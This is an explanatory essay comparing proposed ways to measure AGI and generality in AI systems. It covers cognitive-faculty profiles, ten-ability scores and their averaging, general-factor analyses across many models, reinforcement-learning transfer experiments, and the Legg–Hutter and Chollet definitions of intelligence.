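In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues proposed a way to do the testing that the 2023 scheme had left for later. Morris and Legg worked on both papers. The new framework divides human cognition into ten faculties, based on research in psychology and neuroscience. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
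- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which means knowing and managing one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting habitual responses

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these at once.

Testers would first give a system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be held out, or kept private, because a model might have memorized answers that appeared in its training data. An independent group should check the tasks and the results. The tasks should also vary in format and difficulty, and include some that are easy for people but hard for machines.

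Next, the testers would give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large sample of adults. The sample should represent the population, except that everyone in it has at least an upper secondary education (high school in the United States). Burnell and colleagues chose this minimum because many real-world tasks need abilities that people usually develop through schooling.

Finally, the testers would calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty. This gives a profile of ten percentiles, each with a margin of uncertainty, whereas other researchers combine the results into a single score.

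A system has a significant weakness if it falls below the sample's median on even one faculty. Burnell and colleagues expect such a system to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. For example, a system that can't plan would probably struggle with long projects. But they acknowledge that researchers still need to show how scores on each faculty relate to practical work.

By this standard, most people have a weakness too. Half of the sample is below the median on any given faculty. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. The true share is larger if people who are good at one faculty tend to be good at others, but a system with no weaknesses would still be more consistent than a typical person.

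The 2026 framework's comparison group also makes it more lenient than the 2023 scheme. A system could solve mathematical problems better than most people who finished school but worse than most people who use mathematics at work. It might therefore have no weaknesses under the 2026 framework and still fall short of the 2023 scheme's Competent AGI level. A system could also reach Competent AGI despite a serious weakness in, say, social cognition, because that level requires median performance on only most tasks.

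Burnell and colleagues published profiles of three imaginary systems but no real ones. They found large gaps in the existing tests, especially for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Google announced $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these four faculties and of executive functions.

Another DeepMind paper, from January 2026, proposes a measure of how uneven a profile is. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, first express each score relative to people's scores on the same task:

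*z* = (model's score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary. A *z* of 0 is average for a person, and a *z* of 1 is better than about 84% of people if the scores follow a bell curve. They suggest capping *z* at a limit such as 3 in either direction so that extreme results don't dominate the index. Their jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the model's *z* values across all the tasks.

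A mathematics competition and a set of visual puzzles illustrate the index. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a *z* of 1.99 in mathematics, compared with expert contestants, but −1.02 on the puzzles, for an index of 1.50. The newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 and 0.47, which lowered the index to 0.91. Its scores were more even mainly because it did much better on the puzzles. The example is only meant to show the method, since two tasks are far too few to describe a model.

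If the scores of Systems A and B are again percentiles, A has an index of 0 and B has an index of about 1. But a system at the first percentile on every task would also have an index of 0, because the index measures only how uneven the scores are. A low value is therefore no evidence that a system performs well on any task.

### Testing the model or the whole system

The jaggedness example compares the model alone with people working unaided. Burnell and colleagues instead want to test the whole system, including its instructions, built-in tools and any other models it can call on. Developers often don't disclose how their systems work, so outsiders may be unable to separate the model from the rest. Even if they could, testing the model alone might not show how the system performs in use. Burnell and colleagues add that the human brain also consists of connected parts with different functions.

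Burnell and colleagues recognise that allowing tools makes a model's apparent intelligence depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system looks up historical events on the web, a test of its memory for history measures its ability to search instead. They say that people in the comparison group should at least have the same tools, and that testers will have to consider the problem separately for each test.

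Equal tools make the comparison fairer, but they don't show which part of the system produced the score. If a harness saves notes after each conversation and adds them to the next prompt, the system may score well on remembering what a user said last week, even though the model's weights haven't changed. A buyer may not care, but anyone who wants to know how much a network learned from predicting text would also have to test it without the notes, since the same model can score very differently in another harness.

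## The ten-ability AGI score and the dispute over averaging

A harness that saves notes can partly make up for a model's inability to remember. In October 2025, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues argued in *A Definition of AGI* that such workarounds create an illusion of generality. They proposed scoring AI systems on ten abilities taken from research on human intelligence and averaging the results. GPT-5 got 57% overall but zero for storing long-term memories. An average can hide a gap like that, so other researchers have proposed stricter ways to combine the scores.

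### Ten abilities, ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. They took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many tests and finding which scores were correlated. If people who are good at repeating lists of digits also tend to be good at reordering letters in their heads, the two tests probably draw on the same ability. The theory has three layers, with a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Fourati (2025) notes in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that nearly all major IQ tests have adopted the theory.

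The 33 authors include Kevin McGrew, who helped develop the theory, and Gary Marcus, who had rejected the 2023 claim that AGI was already here.

Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points, divided among smaller skills. GPT-5, for example, scored 7 out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning. It got full marks for deduction (2 points), understanding what other people believe (2) and planning (1), and half marks for finding the rule behind a pattern (2 out of 4). It got nothing for adaptation (1 point), which requires a system to work out an unstated sorting rule after being told only whether each attempt was right.

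These are the full profiles from October 2025:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | – |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | – |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Finding patterns, adaptation |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Images and sounds |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
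| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Making up facts |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Reasoning about images |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Rhythm, music, speech sounds |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and sums |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | |

GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, three abilities for which there is an enormous amount of training text. It earned only 28 of the other 70 points. A third of its 30-point lead over GPT-4 came from images and sound, which GPT-4 could not handle at all in these tests.

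The storage tests measure whether a system remembers things like the name of someone it met yesterday, or the ending of a story draft it read the day before. Both models scored zero because their weights stay fixed after training and each new session starts afresh. A user can paste earlier conversations into a long prompt, but Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, and Hiscott argue in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025) that this is impractical over weeks or months. They say that storage is the only gap that needs a breakthrough, and that ordinary engineering can probably close the others.

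The ten abilities overlap, so equal weights don't give every skill equal influence. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when they received the puzzles as text descriptions instead of images. Poor vision therefore lowers a model's reasoning score as well as its visual processing score. It also affects the scores for working memory, where 4 of the 10 points are for remembering images, and speed, where several tests use pictures.

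### No official score for a 2026 model

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, a paper from November 2026, used the 2025 scores as its profile of a leading model. The 57% describes a model from August 2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since. Nobody can work out a new total from these models' better-known successes, because GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so proving famous conjectures can't raise a model's score there.

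Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a public model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. When the magazine AI Frontiers later reposted Khoja and Hiscott's essay, Khoja added that the latest models had made him more confident in this forecast. A model that still scored zero for storage could get at most 90% from the other nine abilities, but one with half marks for storage and full marks for everything else would reach 95%.

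### Can a strength make up for a zero?

Suppose a specialist scores 100 on five abilities and 0 on the other five, while an all-rounder scores 50 on all ten. Both average 50. Fourati objects that averaging treats strengths as fully making up for weaknesses. In people, abilities depend on one another, and a poor working memory limits how well someone can reason. Many engineered systems are likewise limited by their weakest part.

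Fourati replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages, called generalised means:

AGIₚ = ( (*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) ÷ *n* )^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores, *n* is the number of abilities, and the exponent *p* sets how far a high score can make up for a low one. If *p* is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. For a system with scores of 90 and 10, the result is 50 when *p* is 1 and 18 when *p* is −1 (the harmonic mean). As *p* falls without limit, the result approaches the lower score, 10.

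The formula doesn't work when *p* is exactly 0, because it would require dividing by zero. Its value approaches the geometric mean, which Fourati uses instead:

AGI₀ = (*s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

For scores of 90 and 10, this gives 30. Fourati's integrated measure is the average of all the results as *p* runs from −1 to 1, so it combines lenient and strict ways of scoring. The specialist and the all-rounder now come out very differently:

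| Way of combining the scores | Specialist | All-rounder |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (*p* = 1) | 50 | 50 |
| *p* = 0.5 | 25 | 50 |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 0 | 50 |
| Integrated measure | 12 | 50 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 50 |

Fourati applied the same methods to the October 2025 profiles:

| Model | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0 | *p* = −0.5 | *p* = −1 | Integrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
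| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

GPT-5 is more than halfway to AGI, as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, when measured by the arithmetic mean, but about a quarter of the way there by the integrated measure.

### Where the 16 comes from

GPT-5's geometric mean ought to be 0, because multiplying by its zero for storage makes the whole product zero. Fourati gets 16 by replacing every zero with 0.000001, which he describes as the smallest competence a test could detect. The main text of his paper gives scores from 0 to 100. On that scale, the published profile produces

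(90 × 100 × 100 × 70 × 40 × 0.000001 × 40 × 40 × 60 × 30)^(1/10) ≈ 10

The paper's appendix instead converts scores to a scale from 0 to 1 before taking geometric means. This makes the same floor a hundred times higher relative to the other scores, and the result is about 15. The remaining one-point difference from Fourati's figure of 16 may come from working memory. If GPT-5 had scored 50 for working memory instead of 40, its geometric mean would be 16 and its arithmetic mean would be 58, which are the figures Fourati reports. The published profile has an arithmetic mean of 57.

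The score of 16 therefore depends mostly on the floor. A floor of 1 on the 0 to 100 scale would raise it to 39. The integrated measure changes much less. Recalculated from the published profile, it is about 23 with the floor on either scale and about 22 with a true zero.

However, the integrated measure depends on the range of exponents. A system with a true zero in any ability scores 0 for every *p* at or below 0, which is half of Fourati's range. If the range started at 0 instead of −1, GPT-5's score would double. Fourati chose the range as a compromise, because lower exponents reduce almost every uneven profile to near zero and higher ones hide serious gaps.

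The strict averages are also very sensitive to small changes near zero. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 for storage and is otherwise identical. Its arithmetic mean would rise by only 3 points, but its integrated score would jump to about 54. This may be reasonable if memory holds back everything else. But raising the storage score from 0 to just 1 would lift the geometric mean from 0 to 39, even though the model would still forget nearly everything.

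The division into ten abilities also affects the result. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* notes that older versions of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory treated storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability. If we merge them, GPT-5 scores 20 for the combined ability, the average of 0 and 40. This leaves nine scores, none of them zero. The arithmetic mean rises from 57 to 61, but the geometric mean rises from 0 to 54, although the model itself has not changed.

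Splitting abilities has the opposite effect. GPT-5's 70 for reasoning is an average that includes a zero for adaptation. When Fourati took the geometric mean of the smaller skills, keeping their weights, the 70 fell to 19, and the model's scores for vision, hearing and speed fell almost to zero. Anyone who uses a strict average therefore needs a good reason for how they divide the abilities.

Fourati offers some outside evidence for the integrated measure. GPT-5's score of 24 is close to the 10% to 18% that versions of it scored on a difficult set of reasoning puzzles, and GPT-4's 7 is close to its 6% on another hard test. This is weak support, because a model's score on a test depends on how hard the questions are. Scores on an easier set of puzzles would have matched the arithmetic mean instead.

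The same problem arises when Fourati applies the method to 17 existing benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro, a leading model of November 2025, scored 67 on the integrated measure. Its score is nearly three times GPT-5's, but the two figures summarise different tests, so the ratio doesn't measure relative progress towards AGI. For example, none of the 17 benchmarks tested learning over weeks, where GPT-5's weakness greatly lowered its score.

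### Scoring by the worst result

Chojecki (2025) takes a stricter approach in *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, grouping tests into families such as reasoning, memory and tool use. A system's score for each family is its lowest score on any set of tests in that family. To reach a given level, the system must meet a threshold in every family and keep meeting it when testers vary the tests. The all-rounder would pass at a threshold of 40 and the specialist would fail, while both would fail at 60.

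This method suits decisions where one failure is enough to cause harm. A hospital would not want an assistant's excellent knowledge of drugs to make up for an inability to remember which patient it was discussing. The method is less useful for tracking progress. Fourati points out that the lowest score changes only when the weakest ability improves, so GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero. Adding another set of tests can also only lower Chojecki's scores or leave them unchanged, and one badly designed set could lower a whole family's score.

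Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI is close to a worst-case rule. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition requires a system to match an educated adult across the whole profile, which the models tested in 2025 did not do. Since no ability can score above 100, all of these averages reach 100 only when every ability does, so the dispute is about how to describe systems that fall short.

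Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the total can mislead. They warn that a system scoring 90% overall but nothing for storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the profile along with the total. If the storage score were exactly zero, Fourati's integrated measure would give that system about 36. A buyer could learn what is wrong with the system from the profile, but not from either number.

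### Separating generality from capability

All these methods treat a score of 50 as meaning the same thing for every ability. But a system might get 50% by solving all the easy tasks and none of the hard ones, or by solving half the tasks at every level of difficulty. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) distinguish these cases in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*. They call a system fully general if it solves every task up to some level of difficulty, however low.

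Their method needs a difficulty rating, *h*, for every task. Testers work out ψ(*h*), the share of tasks of difficulty *h* that the system solves, and plot it as a curve. Capability is the area under the curve:

capability Ψ = ∫ ψ(*h*) d*h*

They then calculate the spread, which shows how far the curve departs from a clean drop from 1 to 0:

spread *S* = √( 2 ∫ *h* ψ(*h*) d*h* − Ψ² )

Generality is 1 ÷ *S*, so a smaller spread means a more general system.

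Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. The all-rounder solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder. Its capability is 5 and its spread is √(25 − 25) = 0, so its generality is infinite. The specialist solves every task in five subjects and none in the other five, so it solves half the tasks at each difficulty. Its capability is also 5, but its spread is √(50 − 25) = 5, so its generality is 0.2. The measure distinguishes the two without a list of subjects, though the test must include tasks from all of them.

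Similar scores across tests can therefore be misleading. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe two imaginary systems that both average 62.5% on six tests. One scores about the same on every test, while the other fails two tests completely. The second is more general because it is reliable on easy questions in every subject and gets worse as questions become harder. The first fails every question in one subject, including the easy ones, but its scores hide this gap because those questions are scattered across the tests.

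They also applied the measure to people, animals and software, with generality rescaled to run from −1 to 1. In one experiment, 496 people solved mazes. Their generality averaged 0.31 and had almost no correlation with their capability (0.03), so the two can vary separately. In another, 48 people and 12 programs continued series of letters. Two programs based on arithmetic progressions did very well overall but were less general than most of the people, because they solved some hard series but failed easier ones that followed a different kind of pattern.

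The main problem is rating how hard each task is. Most people can easily recall yesterday's conversation, but GPT-5 could not do it at all. Yet few people could match GPT-5 at competition mathematics. GPT-5 looks much less general if the ratings are based on human results than if they are based on the results of other language models. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found a similar effect when they compared 419 programs that classify flowers. The most general program was a type of decision tree under one way of rating difficulty and a support vector machine, a different kind of classifier, under another.

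Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) adopt this idea in *On the Measure of a Model*, but their formula measures how widely the tasks a system solves vary around their average difficulty. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 10 therefore counts as less general than one that solves everything up to 5. Under the original formula, both are perfectly general and differ in capability.

### Are human abilities the right list for a machine?

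Hendrycks and colleagues chose the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory because they consider it the best-tested model of human cognition. If AGI means matching a person, a list of human abilities is an obvious place to start, and decades of data make this one less arbitrary than a list a few AI researchers might draw up. The theory also led them to test abilities that AI companies seldom advertise, such as remembering a conversation from the day before. Their definition describes tasks rather than fixed sets of questions, so testers can switch to better tests if developers train models on the old ones.

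Even so, the theory doesn't determine which abilities to include. McGrew's table lists 16 broad abilities, among them smell, touch and movement, which Hendrycks and colleagues leave out. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but gives half the weight in its generality score to sensing and movement. A system that reasoned perfectly but could not sense or move would score 50. The paper measures memory and speed separately, so GPT-5's zero for storage would not affect its generality score.

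A harder objection is that a human test may measure something else in a machine. Repeating a list of 20 words tests a person's memory, but a language model still has the words in its prompt. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that evidence from people cannot show whether a score means the same thing for a machine. This objection weakens the claim that the tests reveal ten underlying abilities more than it weakens the scores as a record of which tasks a system can do. For example, GPT-5's failure to recall yesterday's conversation is a real limitation, whatever the cause.

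Psychologists also design tests to bring out differences between people. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note that these tests usually leave out very easy questions, because everyone gets them right. Those questions could be the most revealing for a machine, which may fail at something any adult can do. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid part of this problem by adding simple everyday requests, such as recalling a grocery list, but a theory built on differences between people gives little guidance about which other universal skills to test.

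Dhar and colleagues define a model's generality without a fixed list, as its expected performance on tasks drawn from the environment where people will use it. They add the difficulty curve because two systems that fail in different places can have the same average. A company could then test a model on the work it needs done. But someone still has to decide how often each kind of task occurs, and those frequencies determine how much each kind counts toward the score, as the 10% weights do. If only 1% of the tasks involved remembering earlier sessions, GPT-5's complete failure at them would lower its score by one point.

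A human list also has the advantage that people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, so a psychologist can learn a lot about someone from a few short tests. The same might not be true of language models. If it isn't, testers will need to check many more skills separately before they can call a model general.

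## Do abilities rise together? A study of 39 models

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single general intelligence, *g*, explains why people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. In this sense, "general" means that scores on different tests rise and fall together across a group. This meaning does not depend on how many abilities there are or how strong they are.

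Three models that scored 10, 20 and 30 on every test would fit this sense of "general" perfectly, though all three are poor. A test that every model fails completely has no effect on the result, because it shows no differences between models. If every model scored zero for storing long-term memories, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did, researchers could still find a very strong general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation across many tests.

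### How much one number can capture

Researchers often look for a general factor using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between models.

Suppose there are three tests, and each pair has a correlation of 0.8. We first rescale the scores so that each test has a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, which makes 3 in all. The best total here weights the tests equally. The variance of their sum is 3, plus twice the correlation for each of the three pairs, which gives 3 + 4.8 = 7.8. The method requires the squares of the weights to add up to 1, so we divide by 3 and get 2.6. The first component therefore carries 2.6 ÷ 3, or 87%, of the variance. For *k* tests that all have the same correlation *r*, the formula is:

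share of the first component = (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) ÷ *k*

The share is 60% when three tests all correlate with each other at 0.4, and it would still be 33% if they were unrelated. A share of 60% may therefore reflect only modest correlations.

### The rise and apparent fall of the general factor

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute applied this method to 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Krakauer looked for their scores on 14 benchmarks, or standard tests, mostly in the developers' own reports, and found only 246 of the 546 possible scores (45%, though Krakauer gives 42%). This was partly because many of the tests did not exist when the early models came out.

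Nineteen models had scores on all five of the main tests, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. One component carried 90% of the variance, compared with 40% to 60% in studies of people. Krakauer then grouped the models by release date, leaving out the science test:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
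|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period begins with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that models were becoming more specialised, but the 64% is based on only four models. Krakauer shuffled the scores to remove any real correlation and see what chance could produce. With seven models and four tests, about one shuffle in twenty still gave a first component of 64% or more. With four models this would happen more often, so the last row is almost no evidence either way.

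The evidence for the decline from 92% to 77% on all five tests is a little stronger, because each of the two middle periods included seven models. But the decline may be due to rising scores rather than specialisation. The models' average score rose from 59% to 80% between those periods. As models approach full marks, the differences between them shrink and chance accounts for more of those that remain, which lowers the correlations.

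Krakauer also removed the first component and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, which Krakauer interprets as trade-offs, for example between knowledge and programming. But the method itself produces much of this pattern. The five tests had nearly equal weights, so removing the component is almost the same as subtracting each model's own average. A model that is above its average on one test must be below it on another. With five tests, this alone would produce an average correlation of about −0.25, close to the −0.24 that Krakauer found.

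There is better evidence that some tests form groups. When Krakauer removed only the effect of release date, the correlation was 0.90 between school arithmetic and programming and 0.86 between competition mathematics and graduate science, but only 0.47 between school arithmetic and graduate science.

### Larger samples

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models from the website Hugging Face. Many were slight variations on one another, so they kept 591. The average correlation between the 12 tests was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. This is less than Krakauer's 90%, but Ilić and Gignac used a different statistical model, which separates the general factor from variation that only some of the tests share. By the formula above, the first principal component of 12 tests correlated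 at 0.73 would account for about 75% of the variance.

In people, the average correlation is only 0.45 to 0.50. Ilić and Gignac suggest some ordinary reasons for the difference. Models don't get tired, and several of the tests had over a thousand questions, which makes the scores more reliable. The tests were also quite similar. Three measures of knowledge correlated at 0.98 or higher with one another, and none of the 12 tests covered vision, short-term memory or speed.

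Ilić and Gignac ask whether their factor represents intelligence or only achievement, meaning skills and knowledge that a model has already acquired. They left the question open, although Krakauer reports that they settled on achievement. Correlations can't answer it, because students' marks would also show a strong general factor if some students crammed for every exam and others for none.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a weaker general factor, with the first component explaining about half the variance. The tests were more varied, including operating a computer and understanding video. Epoch AI also had to estimate missing scores, so its figure is not directly comparable with the others. The second component was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at carrying out tasks with software but weaker at vision and advanced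 mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness".

Two other studies also found a strong general factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variance. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, ran 65 models on the same 163 tasks, which avoided missing scores. The first component explained almost 70% of the variance, and up to two more were larger than expected by chance.

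Krumdick and colleagues also used the general factor, along with two or three narrower ones, to predict how models would perform. They chose 16 questions for each model and used its answers to predict its scores on 112 other tasks, with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. So a few short tests can tell us a lot about a language model, as they can about a person, at least on tasks like these. The main analysis left out reasoning models, but a small trial with Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggested that the method would work for them too.

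### Correlation without a single ability

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on each one.

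Progress over time can create a correlation even in the contingent world. If developers improved law, programming and mathematics through three unrelated projects, a model from 2025 would still beat one from 2020 at all three. Krakauer found that release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance on each of the five tests. After he subtracted this trend, all ten correlations were still positive and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, so time explains only part of the pattern. But the correction does not account for differences between models released at the same time, such as their size or their developers' budgets.

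*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) examined the effect of model size on 19 reasoning and language tasks. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns allowed for each model's number of parameters. Kearns argues that the general factor is partly a stand-in for size. In a standard analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variance. Kearns's preferred statistical model replaced it with two factors, at 41% and 36%. However, that model also rescaled the scores to allow for each test's floor and ceiling, and rescaling them without including size gave almost the same split. The number of "abilities" researchers find can therefore depend on how they scale the scores.

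Even a perfect correlation with model size would not distinguish between Epoch AI's two worlds, because a larger network might have more of one general ability or more room for separate skills. Shared training data raises the same problem. Developers use overlapping collections of web text, and a model that learns more from them will probably know more law and more chemistry, even if the two are unrelated inside the network.

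Developers also know which benchmarks people will use to judge their models. A company that can afford to prepare a model for one famous test can usually afford to prepare it for several. Stanford HAI (2026), a university institute that publishes a yearly report on AI, warns about such gaming and about errors in the tests. It cites a review that found that 42% of the questions in GSM8K, the school arithmetic test that Krakauer used, were invalid.

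Psychologists have long debated similar explanations for *g*. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that correlations can arise when tests draw on overlapping sets of small abilities. If each test uses 50 unrelated, equally important skills, and any two tests share 25 of them, the correlation between any two tests is 0.5, close to the human average, even though no skill is general. In another theory, mutualism, separate abilities help one another develop, as when better reading makes it easier to learn history.

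Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual test that models have not been prepared for and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. This is hard because outsiders don't know what models saw in training. One of Haznitrama and colleagues' tests comes fairly close to what Epoch AI suggests. In it, a model sees a grid of shapes with one missing and has to choose the shape that completes the pattern. Scores on this test had almost no correlation (0.09) with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, though the correlation was 0.86 for their full set of three tests. They compared at most ten models, so the low correlation is only a hint that the general factor may not extend to reasoning about images.

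### Does training on checkable tasks make models specialists?

Experiments can avoid some of these problems. If researchers train a model on mathematics alone and its programming improves, the two abilities must be connected in some way. Such experiments are also relevant to Krakauer's suggestion that models are specialising, because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning with tasks whose answers a program can check, especially in mathematics and programming.

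Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 models that developers had tuned for reasoning. Most of those that did well at mathematics had not improved much elsewhere. To find out why, Huan and colleagues trained copies of one model, with 14 billion parameters, on the same mathematics problems. Some copies learned by imitating a stronger model's worked solutions. Another learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer. The table compares it with the imitator that did best at mathematics:

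| Average score | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Programming (one test) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Conversation, instructions and similar (four tests) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Imitating only mathematical solutions made this model somewhat narrower, while reinforcement learning improved all three scores. As with the chess models, the effect of imitation on breadth depends on the text being imitated.

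Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, compared different kinds of reinforcement learning on a smaller model. They trained one copy on 5,000 mathematics problems, using an automatic answer checker. Its score on a programming test rose from 58.5 to 82.9, although the training included no programming, and its score for open-ended conversation rose from 4.3 to 29.9. They trained another copy on conversation, using a model trained on human preferences to score its replies. This copy reached 61.2 for conversation and did almost as well as the first at mathematics and programming.

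So training on checkable problems did not make the model worse at conversation, but it improved conversation much less than direct practice did. A model can improve at everything while its abilities become more uneven. Training in one area can also help another much more than the reverse. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that training on mathematics helped in all three other areas tested, while training in those areas did little for mathematics or made it worse.

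These experiments support something between Epoch AI's two worlds, since practice in one subject carries over to some subjects more than others. They used small models and short training runs, usually in one subject, whereas leading developers train much larger models on many subjects at once. The evidence on those larger models is mostly benchmark scores. Epoch AI found that progress sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, but its evidence comes mainly from programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, so other abilities may not have sped up as much.

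Amin (2026) compared programming and science scores for 34 models that ten developers released between 2024 and 2026. The correlation was still 0.72, much higher than the 0.43 average for Krakauer's last four models. But developers differed in emphasis. When one score rose, the other rose much more for Google's models than for DeepSeek's, and DeepSeek shifted from emphasizing reasoning to emphasizing programming between releases. Developers can apparently push a model towards one kind of work without breaking the general link between its abilities.

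## ARC-AGI: general as the ability to learn new tasks

Developers can't prepare a model for every task people will give it, so high scores on familiar tasks may not show how well it handles unfamiliar ones. Two definitions of intelligence center on unfamiliar tasks. Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter expressed theirs as a formula in 2007. François Chollet, then at Google, proposed the other in 2019, with a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. When the newest version of the test, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%, but by November one of them had scored 100%.

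### Legg and Hutter: reward in every possible environment

*Universal Intelligence* (2007) condenses psychologists' definitions of intelligence into an agent's ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". After each action, the agent receives an observation and a reward from the environment. In one example, the agent is rewarded for correctly guessing how many of two coins will land heads. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess.

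The score adds up the agent's results over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- **π** is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- **μ** is one environment.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
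- **K(μ)** is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- **Υ(π)** is the agent's universal intelligence.

A perfect result adds about 0.001 to the score in an environment that takes 10 bits to describe, but only about a billionth in one that takes 30 bits. An agent therefore can't make up for failing in simple environments by excelling in a complicated one. Deep Blue would score very low, because chess takes many bits to describe and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter show that it would score lower than a crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards.

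Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge that building a practical test from the formula is not straightforward.

The formula gives a model that learned a game from web text the same credit as one that works out the rules during play, although Legg and Hutter remark that solving a hard problem immediately reflects experience, not intelligence. Human text is full of simple patterns, so training on it probably helps in some simple environments, but the environments people write about are a small part of the sum. Legg and Hutter suspected that even people might not score very highly, because much of the brain is specialised for human senses, and a model trained on human text could have a similar bias.

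### Chollet: skill that money can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objected to judging AI by its skill at any particular task, because developers can raise that skill by adding training data. Suppose a program stores millions of situations from a video game, each with a good move, and handles each new situation by using the move stored with the most similar one. With enough data, it could master almost any game and still be useless at everything else.

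Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it using abilities that also work elsewhere. We can't assume the same of a machine. OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top players. Once the public could play against it, people who were not champions took only days to find reliable ways to beat it.

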